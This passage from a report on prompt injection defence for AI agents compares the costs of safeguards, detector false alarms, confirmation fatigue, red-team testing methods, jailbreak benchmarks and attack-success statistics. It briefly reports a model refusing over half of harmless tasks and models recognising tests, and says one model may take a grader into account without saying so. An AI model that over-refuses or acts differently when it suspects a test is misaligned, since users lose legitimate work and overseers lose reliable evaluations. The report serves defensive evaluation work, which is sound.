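Adversarial training can also make an agent less able to complete its tasks. He et al. measured this for the two small models they had retrained on attacks from RL-Hammer and PISmith. The table shows benign utility, the share of 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks that an agent completed with no attack present. "Imitation" means supervised fine-tuning on recorded actions.

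| Model and source of attacks | Before | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer | 61.86% | 54.64% | 49.48% |
| Qwen3-4B, PISmith | 61.86% | 60.82% | 53.61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RL-Hammer | 40.21% | 29.90% | 15.46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PISmith | 40.21% | 25.77% | 16.49% |

In the worst case, Llama went from completing 39 tasks to 15. Imitation reduced task completion more than reinforcement learning did in all four rows. The researchers suggest this is because an agent that copies recorded actions never acts for itself during training, so it gets no feedback if it begins to stop whenever a text contains a command. Many harmless texts contain commands, so the agent then fails ordinary tasks.

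Reinforcement learning discourages agents from stopping early out of caution, because they get no reward when they do. But in the same study, the models trained by imitation were more resistant to prompt injection, so a vendor using these two methods would have had to choose between security and usefulness.

PIPETTE's own training method largely avoids this choice. After it, Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of the ordinary tasks and Llama 41.24%, slightly more than before training. The gains were only three tasks and one task, so they are better evidence that the method did no harm than that it made the agents more capable. The attacks account for part of this result. When the simpler methods used PIPETTE's attacks, Qwen3-4B still completed 59.79% of the tasks after reinforcement learning and 58.76% after imitation.

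The result also held for a larger model, Qwen3.6 27B, which completed 92.78% of ordinary tasks after PIPETTE's training, compared with 93.81% before it and 84.54% with SecOPD, the earlier defence. In these tests, Meta-SecAlign lowered Llama's completion rate by about ten percentage points, much more than the one or two points its developers had reported for three models.

PIPETTE did reduce the share of tasks the model completed under attack. During the two adaptive searches, the original Qwen3.6 27B completed 97.5% of users' tasks, and the hardened version completed 87.5% in one search and 90.0% in the other. That is three or four more failures in 40 tasks, a modest loss given how many attacks the training stopped.

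### Ten thousand false alarms

A filter doesn't change the model, but it makes mistakes of its own, and when attacks are rare, most of the documents it flags can be harmless. Suppose a company's agents read a million documents, 10 of which contain an injection, and its detector catches 90% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents. The detector would flag about 9 injections and 10,000 harmless documents.

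injections caught = 10 × 0.90 = 9

false alarms = 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Only about one alarm in 1,100 is genuine. A detector that caught every injection would find one more. To make half the alarms genuine, the company would have to cut the false alarm rate from one document in 100 to about one in 110,000.

The burden then depends on what happens after an alarm. If an employee spent a minute on each one, the reviews would take about 167 hours, or a month of full-time work. If the software discarded every flagged document, agents would lose 10,000 harmless documents, and users might never learn why their tasks failed. Warning the agent is much less of a burden, but it leaves the suspicious text in place.

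Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives unusually detailed figures for a related check. Auto mode uses a classifier to review the riskier actions of Anthropic's coding agent and block those it classifies as dangerous. A fast first stage is designed to err on the side of flagging actions, and a slower second stage rechecks the flagged ones.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Simulated data leaks missed |
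|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

In a session with 200 harmless actions like those in the test, the first stage alone would block about 17, and the two stages together would usually block one or none. After a wrong block, the agent normally just looks for another way to proceed. But adding the second stage also lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic measured the 17% miss rate on only 52 real examples, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

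### Delay and computing time

Safeguards also take time to run. He et al. timed several of them on Qwen3-4B, using ordinary office tasks involving email, calendars and files. The table's other columns cover all four of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces, with fixed attacks.

| Safeguard | Seconds per office task | Ordinary tasks completed | User's tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
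|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 61.9% | 44.5% | 33.3% |
| PromptGuard | 5.1 | 63.9% | 25.5% | 10.3% |
| PIGuard | 5.6 | 63.9% | 33.8% | 3.3% |
| DataSentinel | 43.8 | 57.7% | 36.1% | 23.4% |
| MELON | 8.9 | 54.6% | 37.7% | 3.9% |
| PIPETTE (retraining) | 4.6 | 65.0% | 57.9% | 0.5% |

PromptGuard and PIGuard are small classifiers, and each adds about a second. DataSentinel first tests the text on another model, which made these tasks take ten times as long. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request hidden, which roughly doubles the wait. These ratios apply to a small, fast agent, and a one-second check would matter less to an agent that works for an hour.

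The two classifiers did not reduce Qwen3-4B's performance on ordinary tasks, but under attack the model completed fewer user tasks with them than without them. When the classifiers find an injection, they discard the whole tool result, including the part the user needs.

Detectors can also do much more damage to ordinary work. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) reports that one detector cut the share of ordinary tasks GPT-4o completed from 83.0% to 41.5%. A vendor therefore has to measure false alarms with its own agent and documents.

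At a large vendor, the main expense is running a classifier on all traffic. The best published figures are for Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers, which look for help with dangerous weapons, so they are only a guide to what an injection detector would cost. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version increased computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. The new version adds about 1% to the computing cost of Claude Opus 4 and refuses 0.05% of harmless queries.

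Most of the saving comes from not using the expensive classifier on everything. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe an intermediate design in which a cheap classifier checked all the traffic and sent about 10% of it to a second one that cost three times as much. If the second classifier costs one unit per conversation, the average cost is

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

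The lightweight classifier accounts for about 77% of that total because it has to check everything. The researchers therefore replaced it with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the model already computes while answering, which adds almost no computation. A business that uses someone else's model through an online service normally can't use a probe because it doesn't have access to those numbers.

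It is less clear how much computing power OpenAI's checks use. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for language models, reports that OpenAI monitors all tool use by its Astra model for signs of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI says only that this takes significant computing power. To avoid delaying replies, it also runs one of its slower safety models after the fact in some cases, which adds risk because an agent may act before the check finishes.

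### Tasks lost under CaMeL

CaMeL offers a stronger guarantee than a classifier but can make an agent less useful. Its privileged model writes a program before any tool returns output, so it needs information in advance about the form that output will take. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add this information to every tool's description before their agents worked reasonably well. Developers would have to do this once for each set of tools.

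Estimates of the remaining loss vary widely. These are the shares of ordinary AgentDojo tasks completed in tests by Bhagwatkar and colleagues (the first row) and He and colleagues (the other two):

| Model | Without CaMeL | With CaMeL | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.0% | 53.6% | −29.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.9% | 57.7% | −4.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.2% | 41.2% | +1.0 |

The first row probably deserves the least weight. Bhagwatkar and colleagues could not fully reproduce CaMeL's results, so they compared its published figure with their own measurement of GPT-4o. Differences between the two tests may explain some of the gap.

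On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial tasks for teams of agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues found an average loss of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, lost 13.4 points on average. Adding separate channels for instructions and data increased their loss by less than one point. If models keep getting better at planning ahead, CaMeL may become easier to accept, but losing one task in eight would still annoy most customers.

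Fable 5 also refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks in the researchers' extension of AgentDojo, possibly because it associated the benchmark with attacks. If so, the refusals are a fault of the test, and ordinary users might never encounter them.

CaMeL also uses more computing. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, written by its developers, Debenedetti and colleagues, reports that CaMeL needs about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. A business that pays by the token would have a higher bill.

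Whether the protection is worth the lost work depends on how common attacks are and what they can do:

ordinary tasks lost per attack stopped ≈ share of tasks lost ÷ (share of tasks attacked × fall in attack success rate)

CaMeL reduced the attack success rate on Qwen3-4B by 31.6 percentage points, but it also reduced the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks by 4.1 points. If one task in 100,000 contained an attack, as in the example of the million documents, the company would lose about 13,000 ordinary tasks for each attack it stopped. That could be reasonable for an agent that controls a bank account, but not for one that only writes summaries.

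### Asking users too often

Asking users to confirm an agent's actions takes little computing but a lot of their attention. Security researchers had long warned that people would stop reading these requests, and Anthropic now has data on this from Claude Code, where users had to approve many commands before the agent could run them. By August 2026 they were approving 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably harmless, so that rate alone is weak evidence that users had stopped reading. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, so they did pay attention when a decision seemed worth making.

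Stronger evidence came from an experiment in which a research company paid 1,053 people to work on code with the agent. In each session, it replaced one approval request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the participants, 143 (13.6%) stopped the command. The share who stopped it was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of how long the session had lasted.

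The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been more careless than real users. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product. The decline during a session is harder to dismiss, although the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones clicking fastest.

Many users had already found ways to avoid confirmation requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off, and about half of active command-line users had written rules that approved certain commands in advance. Too many confirmations can therefore leave an agent with less protection than a few would. They also slow people down, though how much is hard to tell. Business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, but the teams that adopted it may already have been the most productive.

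### Retesting every release

A vendor has to repeat its tests whenever it changes the model or the safeguards. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic ran automated or previously collected attacks in 40 coding scenarios and 14 desktop scenarios, with 200 attempts each, and in 129 browser scenarios, with 10 attempts each, for a total of 12,090 attempts. It tested the model with and without extended reasoning, and with and without outside safeguards, which brings the total to about 48,000. Anthropic also ran a week-long bounty for human attackers and two benchmarks built from earlier contests.

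Testing takes more work as models improve. Ruling out a success rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 failed attacks in a row, ten times as many as ruling out a rate above 1%. Human attackers also need more time. In tests by Guo and colleagues, paid attackers made about 90 attempts for each task on which they beat GPT-5-Mini and about 450 for each task on which they beat GPT-5-Mini-R.

Old attacks also need retesting, because a fix can create new failures. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks attacking auto mode's classifier, and Anthropic then strengthened it. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Businesses that build on a vendor's model must do similar testing on a smaller scale, checking their own prompts and tools before they switch to a new release.

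### Who pays, and what vendors have not disclosed

Vendors decide how much of the computing cost to charge customers for directly. Auto mode's classifier uses extra tokens for each action it checks, and on 7 August 2026 Anthropic stopped charging most Claude Code subscribers for them. Customers who paid by the token or used the model through a cloud provider still had to pay, though Anthropic planned to end that charge within about a month. A vendor that drops the charge must accept a lower profit or recover the cost through its general prices.

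Vendors have published much less about costs than about success rates. Guo and colleagues report how retraining changed the model's scores, but they don't state in the body of their paper how much computing it took. OpenAI compared the training of GPT-Red to some of its largest post-training runs, but gave no figure that outsiders could use to estimate the cost in money.

The most important missing figures are false alarm rates. In browser tests, Anthropic found that its safeguards cut successful attacks on Claude Mythos 5 from 29.7% of attempts to zero. The system card's section on prompt injection doesn't give the share of harmless pages that those safeguards flag, or how much they cost to run. Auto mode also includes a probe that scans web pages, files and other tool results for injections, much like the detector in the million-document example. Anthropic published a false alarm rate for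 the classifier that checks the agent's actions, but not for this probe.

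## Testing whether a fix generalises

A patched model may have a low attack success rate on an easy test because it has learned to ignore strangers' instructions in general, or because it has learned only to recognise the reported attack. To find out which, testers have to change the attack and see whether the patch still works.

### A ladder of tests

Suppose the mail company has patched the office manager's assistant after it recommended the caterer's desserts. The company's engineers can test the patch in five steps, each using a case less like the one originally reported.

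| Test | What the engineers try | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Reported case | The caterer's original email, many times | The patch works on this text |
| Rewordings | The same request in other words or elsewhere in the email | The model has not just learned the original wording |
| Unseen strategies | Planted text that misleads the model in a way absent from its training | The patch covers more than the known tricks |
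| Other tools and settings | Planted text in a calendar invitation, a shared document or a web page | The patch does not depend on the text being in an email |
| Adaptive attackers | People or programs that see the assistant's responses and try again | Attackers with that much skill, time and access rarely succeed |

If the assistant still fails on the original email, the patch has failed and there is no need to run the harder tests yet. A pass is weaker evidence, because the model can still fail on other attacks. Gemini 2.5, for example, resisted most attacks written for its predecessor, but attacks aimed at Gemini 2.5 itself succeeded far more often.

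A test on unseen strategies also stops measuring generalisation once engineers study the failures and train on them, because it then measures how well the model has learned those strategies. A vendor needs either a steady supply of new strategies or a set that its engineers don't study or train on.

### 127 paid attackers

OpenAI's work on IH-Challenge shows that the results of these tests can differ widely. On the company's fixed set of prompt injections, GPT-5-Mini-R behaved correctly 100% of the time, up from 44% before the training. Guo and colleagues then paid people to attack the model and let them revise their attacks.

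The attackers were 127 remote workers across the United States. Their qualifications ranged from high school diplomas to doctorates, and about half had bachelor's degrees. Each worker attacked ten combinations of a model and a type of task, with a different type of task each time.

On top of base pay, OpenAI offered a bounty for each combination, set at $30 for every worker assigned to it. Most combinations had 17 workers, so the bounty was usually $510, split among those who succeeded. If all 17 succeeded, each earned $30, but a worker who succeeded alone earned the full $510. This gave workers a reason to persist with the hardest tasks and to keep their methods to themselves, since sharing methods would have made each worker look more skilled than they were.

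| Target | Tasks attacked | Average attempts per task | Tasks on which the attacker succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 271 | 33 | 36.2% |
| GPT-5-Mini-R | 265 | 52 | 11.7% |
| GPT-5-Mini-R with an output monitor | 268 | 43 | 7.1% |

The training clearly helped, since workers succeeded on 31 tasks instead of 98 despite making more attempts against the trained model. The monitor's effect is less certain. Successes fell from 31 to 19 when it was added, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time, and workers also made fewer attempts against the monitored model. A model with a perfect score on a fixed test still failed on more than one task in ten when workers could try again.

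The workers could revise their attacks, but they attacked types of task that GPT-5-Mini-R had trained on. The public benchmark CyberSecEval 2 used unfamiliar tasks with fixed attacks, and there the training helped only slightly. Guo and colleagues did not test unfamiliar tasks against attackers who revise, though a released agent has to deal with both.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) that stronger, adaptive attacks got past other defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection. Anthropic cites the paper as a warning about fixed tests.

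Adaptive tests can also exaggerate the danger. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know how their target is set up, and that repeated attempts make them more likely to be noticed. But anyone can subscribe to a popular assistant and practise on their own account, with no victim to notice. A single planted web page can then reach thousands of agents. For a widely sold product, an adaptive test is probably the better guide.

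### From one attempt to many

An attack that rarely works can still be dangerous if the attacker can repeat it. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success in *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With an attack that works once in 2,000 attempts, someone who made 1,000 attempts would succeed at least once 39% of the time.

Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark provides real figures to compare with the formula. Gray Swan built it with Anthropic, other model developers, and the British and American government institutes that test AI. People competed to attack agents in 28 new scenarios, which covered coding, operating a computer and using other tools. The organisers removed duplicates and selected 1,130 attacks that worked well across several models. Anthropic then ran them on its own models and its competitors':

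| Model | Success with one attempt | Success within 15 attempts | Formula's prediction for 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

The formula predicts too many successes for all three models, and for GPT-5.6 Sol it predicts almost twice as many as there were. Rounding can't account for this, even for Opus 5.

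The likely reason is that some cases are much harder to attack than others. Suppose a model faces 100 cases. Attacks never work in 78 of them and work 14% of the time in the other 22. A single attempt then succeeds 3.1% of the time on average. After 15 attempts on each case, the attacker succeeds in about 90% of the weak cases and none of the strong ones, which is 19.7% of the total. Those figures nearly match GPT-5.6 Sol's, although other mixtures of easy and hard cases would too. Extra attempts help the attacker less than the formula predicts because many of them go to cases where no attempt will work or an earlier one already has.

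Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 operating a computer are a more extreme example. An automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, 2,800 in all. About 15 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in the same scenario. If the scenarios had been equally difficult, the successes should have been spread across about nine of them.

The formula can also predict too few successes, because *p* rises from one attempt to the next if the attacker learns from each failure.

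Because of this unevenness, a vendor should publish both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one did. In Anthropic's coding tests, where the attacker again had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 0.56% of attempts but worked at least once in 13 scenarios. The per-attempt rate is more useful to a business worried about coming across a malicious web page by chance, and the per-scenario rate is more useful to one that expects a persistent attacker.

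### No successes in 129 scenarios

Anthropic's best-known result for Opus 5 is a zero. With the safeguards of auto mode switched on, no attack succeeded against it as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. To see what a zero can rule out, suppose that attacks would succeed in a share *p* of all such scenarios. The chance of seeing no success in 129 independent ones is (1 − *p*)^129. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still consistent with the result at the usual 95% confidence level:

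(1 − *p*)^129 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/129) ≈ 2.3%

When a test finds no failures, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a rough upper limit on the failure rate. A business that tried 30 scenarios of its own and saw no failures could rule out only failure rates above about 10%. No number of scenarios brings this limit down to zero, so testing alone can't settle the dispute over whether a full solution is possible.

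The attackers made ten attempts at each scenario, but these attempts are not independent, because a scenario that resists the first attempt will probably resist the next. The 15 successes in a single computer scenario show how strongly the results can cluster. Counting the attempts as 1,290 independent cases would therefore give a limit of 0.2%, which is too low.

The calculation also assumes a random sample, but Anthropic chose these scenarios deliberately. Professional red-teamers supplied the attacks, and a program checked whether each one had worked. Anthropic kept the scenarios out of training and selected ones in which the agent always sees the planted text. This selection makes the test harder than ordinary browsing, where an agent may never open the page containing the attack. However, the 2.3% limit doesn't apply to strategies that nobody has thought of yet, because a collection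 of known attacks can't represent them.

Test results also depend on which model the attackers practised on. Anthropic describes its tests as adaptive, but the automated attacker in the coding tests had learned on earlier models before it was run on Opus 5. The result shows how well old attacks carry over to the new model, and an attacker that had practised on Opus 5 might have done better. Anthropic had previously held live bounties in which people attacked its latest model, but it was still setting one up for Opus 5 when it published the results on 24 July 2026.

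### One model in several settings

Early in 2026, Anthropic published separate prompt injection results for Claude Opus 4.6 in several kinds of agent. The model resisted attacks much better as a coding agent than when it operated a computer through its screen, so a company that had read only the coding result would have overestimated its resistance in other uses. VentureBeat welcomed such figures as something security managers could finally use to choose a product.

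Later models have been just as uneven. The table gives the share of successful attempts against four Claude models, all with extended reasoning and without outside safeguards, as Anthropic reported them in July:

| Model | Coding | Operating a computer | Browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |

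The attackers and the number of attempts differed between settings, so comparing models within a column is safer than comparing one model's results across a row. In coding, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 are almost equal. In browsing, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded about 30 times as often as those on Sonnet 5, but Mythos 5 resisted attacks better when operating a computer. Sonnet 5's strong resistance in browsing evidently did not carry over fully to a task that also involves reading a screen and clicking on it.

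A model's settings can matter as much as where it is deployed. Turning off extended reasoning raised the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 17.44% in coding but lowered it from 31.5% to 17.8% in browsing. Anthropic doesn't explain why the effects went in opposite directions. A customer who turned reasoning off to save money could not have predicted the effect on one kind of agent from the effect on the other.

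### Tests that have become too easy

A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Anthropic adopted Gray Swan's newer benchmark because its models had been saturating an older one, Agent Red Teaming, for several releases.

OpenAI has a similar problem with its test of known attacks on connectors, the links between ChatGPT and outside services. GPT-5.1 resisted 64.9% of them, and GPT-5.2 resisted 97.1%. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), all three versions of the new model score 99.9% or 100%. OpenAI also reports results on stronger versions of the attacks, aimed at web search and at calls to other software. The next table adds the results from Gray Swan's benchmark:

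| Model | Connector attacks resisted | Search and software attacks resisted | Gray Swan's attacks: success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 91.0% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100% | 94.6% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.9% | 89.7% | 43.9% |

The connector test does not distinguish between the three models. Terra, which is cheaper than the flagship model, Sol, does better than Sol on OpenAI's harder test, but Sol is well ahead on Gray Swan's benchmark. A customer who relied on either of OpenAI's tests could easily pick the model that is weaker against attacks OpenAI did not select.

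A model's score can also change after its release. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5 in April, it reported that the model scored 0.963 on connector attacks, down from 0.998 for the previous model, according to VentureBeat. In July, OpenAI listed GPT-5.5 at 1.000 on its connector test. OpenAI says its comparisons use recent versions of older models and that the values may vary slightly. It may have improved the model, changed the test, or both. A business that had pinned the April version could not assume that the July score applied to it.

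Vendors should keep running saturated tests even though a perfect score is no longer evidence of progress. A sudden drop would be an early sign that a new version had lost an old protection.

### Comparing vendors fairly

More rigorous testing can make a vendor's model look less secure than its competitors'. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI published one score, for attacks it already knew. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 in four settings against attackers who could adapt, and published the poor results along with the good ones. In the headline figures, attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 31.5% against Opus 4.8 in a browser. But on Gray Swan's benchmark, which tested both models, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 20.8% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

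Comparisons on a shared benchmark can still be unequal. Anthropic tested its own models on Gray Swan's attacks without extra safeguards, but it tested competitors' models through their public services, which may have included safeguards. Any hidden safeguards would have helped the competitors, so they can't explain Claude's lead. The choice of attacks can also bias a comparison. Anthropic warns that the result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is not directly comparable because that model was a target in the contest that produced these attacks. Anthropic also helped build the benchmark and ran the comparison itself, so confirmation from someone without a competing product would be useful.

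Safeguards can matter more than the choice of model. In the browser tests, auto mode cut the success rate of attacks against Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.08%, a larger change than the difference between any two models in the table of settings. If one vendor reports on a bare model and another on a finished product, the difference between their figures mostly reflects the safeguards. Developers who build on the bare model need the bare-model figure, while customers who use the vendor's own product need the figure for that product.

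A vendor's summary can also be misleading because failure rates differ by type of injection. In August, OpenAI added results from its automated attacker, GPT-Red, to the GPT-5.6 system card. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), press attention went to the very low failure rate for direct injection, but attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often. The second result matters more to anyone deploying an agent.

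### The newest models, and whether they recognise a test

Vendors report further progress since the summer. In September, Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model on Gray Swan's benchmark. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Progress in one release does not always last into the next. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November, and *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews its system card. OpenAI found that the new models were less resistant to jailbreaks, and it adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. Jailbreaks are a different problem from injection, but fixes for both need retesting with each new release.

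OpenAI also saw more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognises when it is being tested, which could undermine every test described here. A simulated office tends to look artificial, with a nearly empty mailbox, invented companies and one suspicious message. If a model has learned that such scenes are tests, it may be more careful in them than in a real mailbox, and its score would then overstate how safe the product is. Test results can also make a product look worse than it is, as may have happened when Claude Fable 5 refused more than half of the harmless tasks in a version of AgentDojo.

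Testers can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but a model may not write its suspicions down. Anthropic found that Opus 5 voiced suspicion of being tested less often than three earlier models, and Anthropic doesn't know why. When its researchers examined the model's internal activations, they found cases where Opus 5 was taking the grader into account without mentioning it. If a model voices suspicion less often, that is therefore weak evidence that it has stopped noticing tests.

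Mowshowitz expects this trend to make tests more misleading as models improve, so he takes an unchanged score on tests of a model's conduct as a sign that vendors are losing ground. The worry is reasonable, but neither he nor OpenAI has measured how much the results of injection tests change when a model recognises the test. A vendor could measure this directly by running the same attacks in an obviously artificial mailbox and, with the owner's permission, in a copy of a real one, then comparing the success rates.

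OpenAI already does something similar for harmful content. It takes past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this, has the new model rewrite the last reply, and counts how many of the new replies break OpenAI's rules. Real conversations contain fewer clues that the model is being tested. When OpenAI checked the method on GPT-5.5, the predicted rates were typically within a factor of 1.2 of the real ones. The method would be harder to use for prompt injection, because attacks are rare in ordinary traffic and past attacks were aimed at older models.

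### A proposed minimum

Buyers could compare vendors more easily if they all had to pass the same test. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, has proposed one for jailbreaks in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). Its minimum standard is that any leading model should resist well-known jailbreak techniques, alone and in combination, when the user wants help with a cyberattack or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

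The researchers collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them in 1,500 ways. A program chose 1,000 combinations largely at random, and an experienced red-teamer built the other 500. The team tried them on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas, using small samples first to discard combinations that rarely worked. They called a combination a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one area.

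| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for ranking models than as real prices. The counts are probably too low, because when people checked a sample of the automated scoring, they found it had missed 23.6% of the real successes and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. Neither error is large enough to explain the difference between 63 and zero.

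The results also include what looks like a fix that didn't generalise. The expert's combinations produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5. In each of the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. The developer may have concentrated on biology, but Timm and colleagues don't establish the cause.

The standard is sensible as a minimum. The researchers tested each model through the vendor's public service, so the results include any safeguards the vendor applies there. They caution that a model that passes is not necessarily secure, although one that fails lacks protections that competitors already use. If none of 1,000 random combinations of techniques succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 0.3%. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so 300,000 working combinations could remain.

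The standard is much less useful for judging prompt injection, because the researchers tested a chatbot with no agent, no tools and no legitimate user's task to complete. They also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, partly because of the expense. GPT-5.6 Sol did as well as any model on FAR.AI's test, but on Gray Swan's benchmark an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against it 20.0% of the time. A regulator could learn almost nothing from the FAR.AI result about how the model behaves when it reads a stranger's email.

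A similar standard for agents could keep the public threshold, the common test and the regular updates. It would need scenarios in several settings, some of them secret so vendors could not train on them, and a fixed budget for attackers who revise their attacks. It should also count abandoned tasks as failures, since vendors could otherwise pass by making their agents useless.

### What a buyer or regulator should ask to see

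A buyer should start with the vendor's results for the kind of agent it plans to use. For the office manager's assistant, that means tests with email and calendars, since a good score in coding may not carry over. The results should be for the exact version on sale, with the same reasoning setting and the same safeguards. The buyer should then ask for:

- the number of separate scenarios, the number of attempts at each, and the share of both in which attacks succeeded
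- who the attackers were, how long they had, and whether they could revise their attacks against this version of the model
- which of the test's attacks, strategies and tools the vendor had also used in training
- the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed with the same safeguards on, and how often those safeguards raised false alarms
- the date of the last full test, and what the vendor has changed since then

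The number of attacks a vendor has trained on is a poor substitute for any of these, since the PIPETTE experiments suggested that training on more attacks need not make a model more robust. A buyer can also run a modest test using its real prompts and tools and copies of its documents. Sixty varied scenarios without a failure would rule out failure rates above about 5%. That is far from a guarantee, but it would test the product the buyer will use.

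A regulator can require vendors to take the same test under the same conditions, and can have its own staff attack a model before release. The British and American institutes are in a good position to do this because they already hold the full set of attacks from one of Gray Swan's contests. A regulator should also ask for the tests that a vendor ran but did not publish, because a vendor that runs ten tests and reports only the best three can give a misleading impression even if every published figure is correct.
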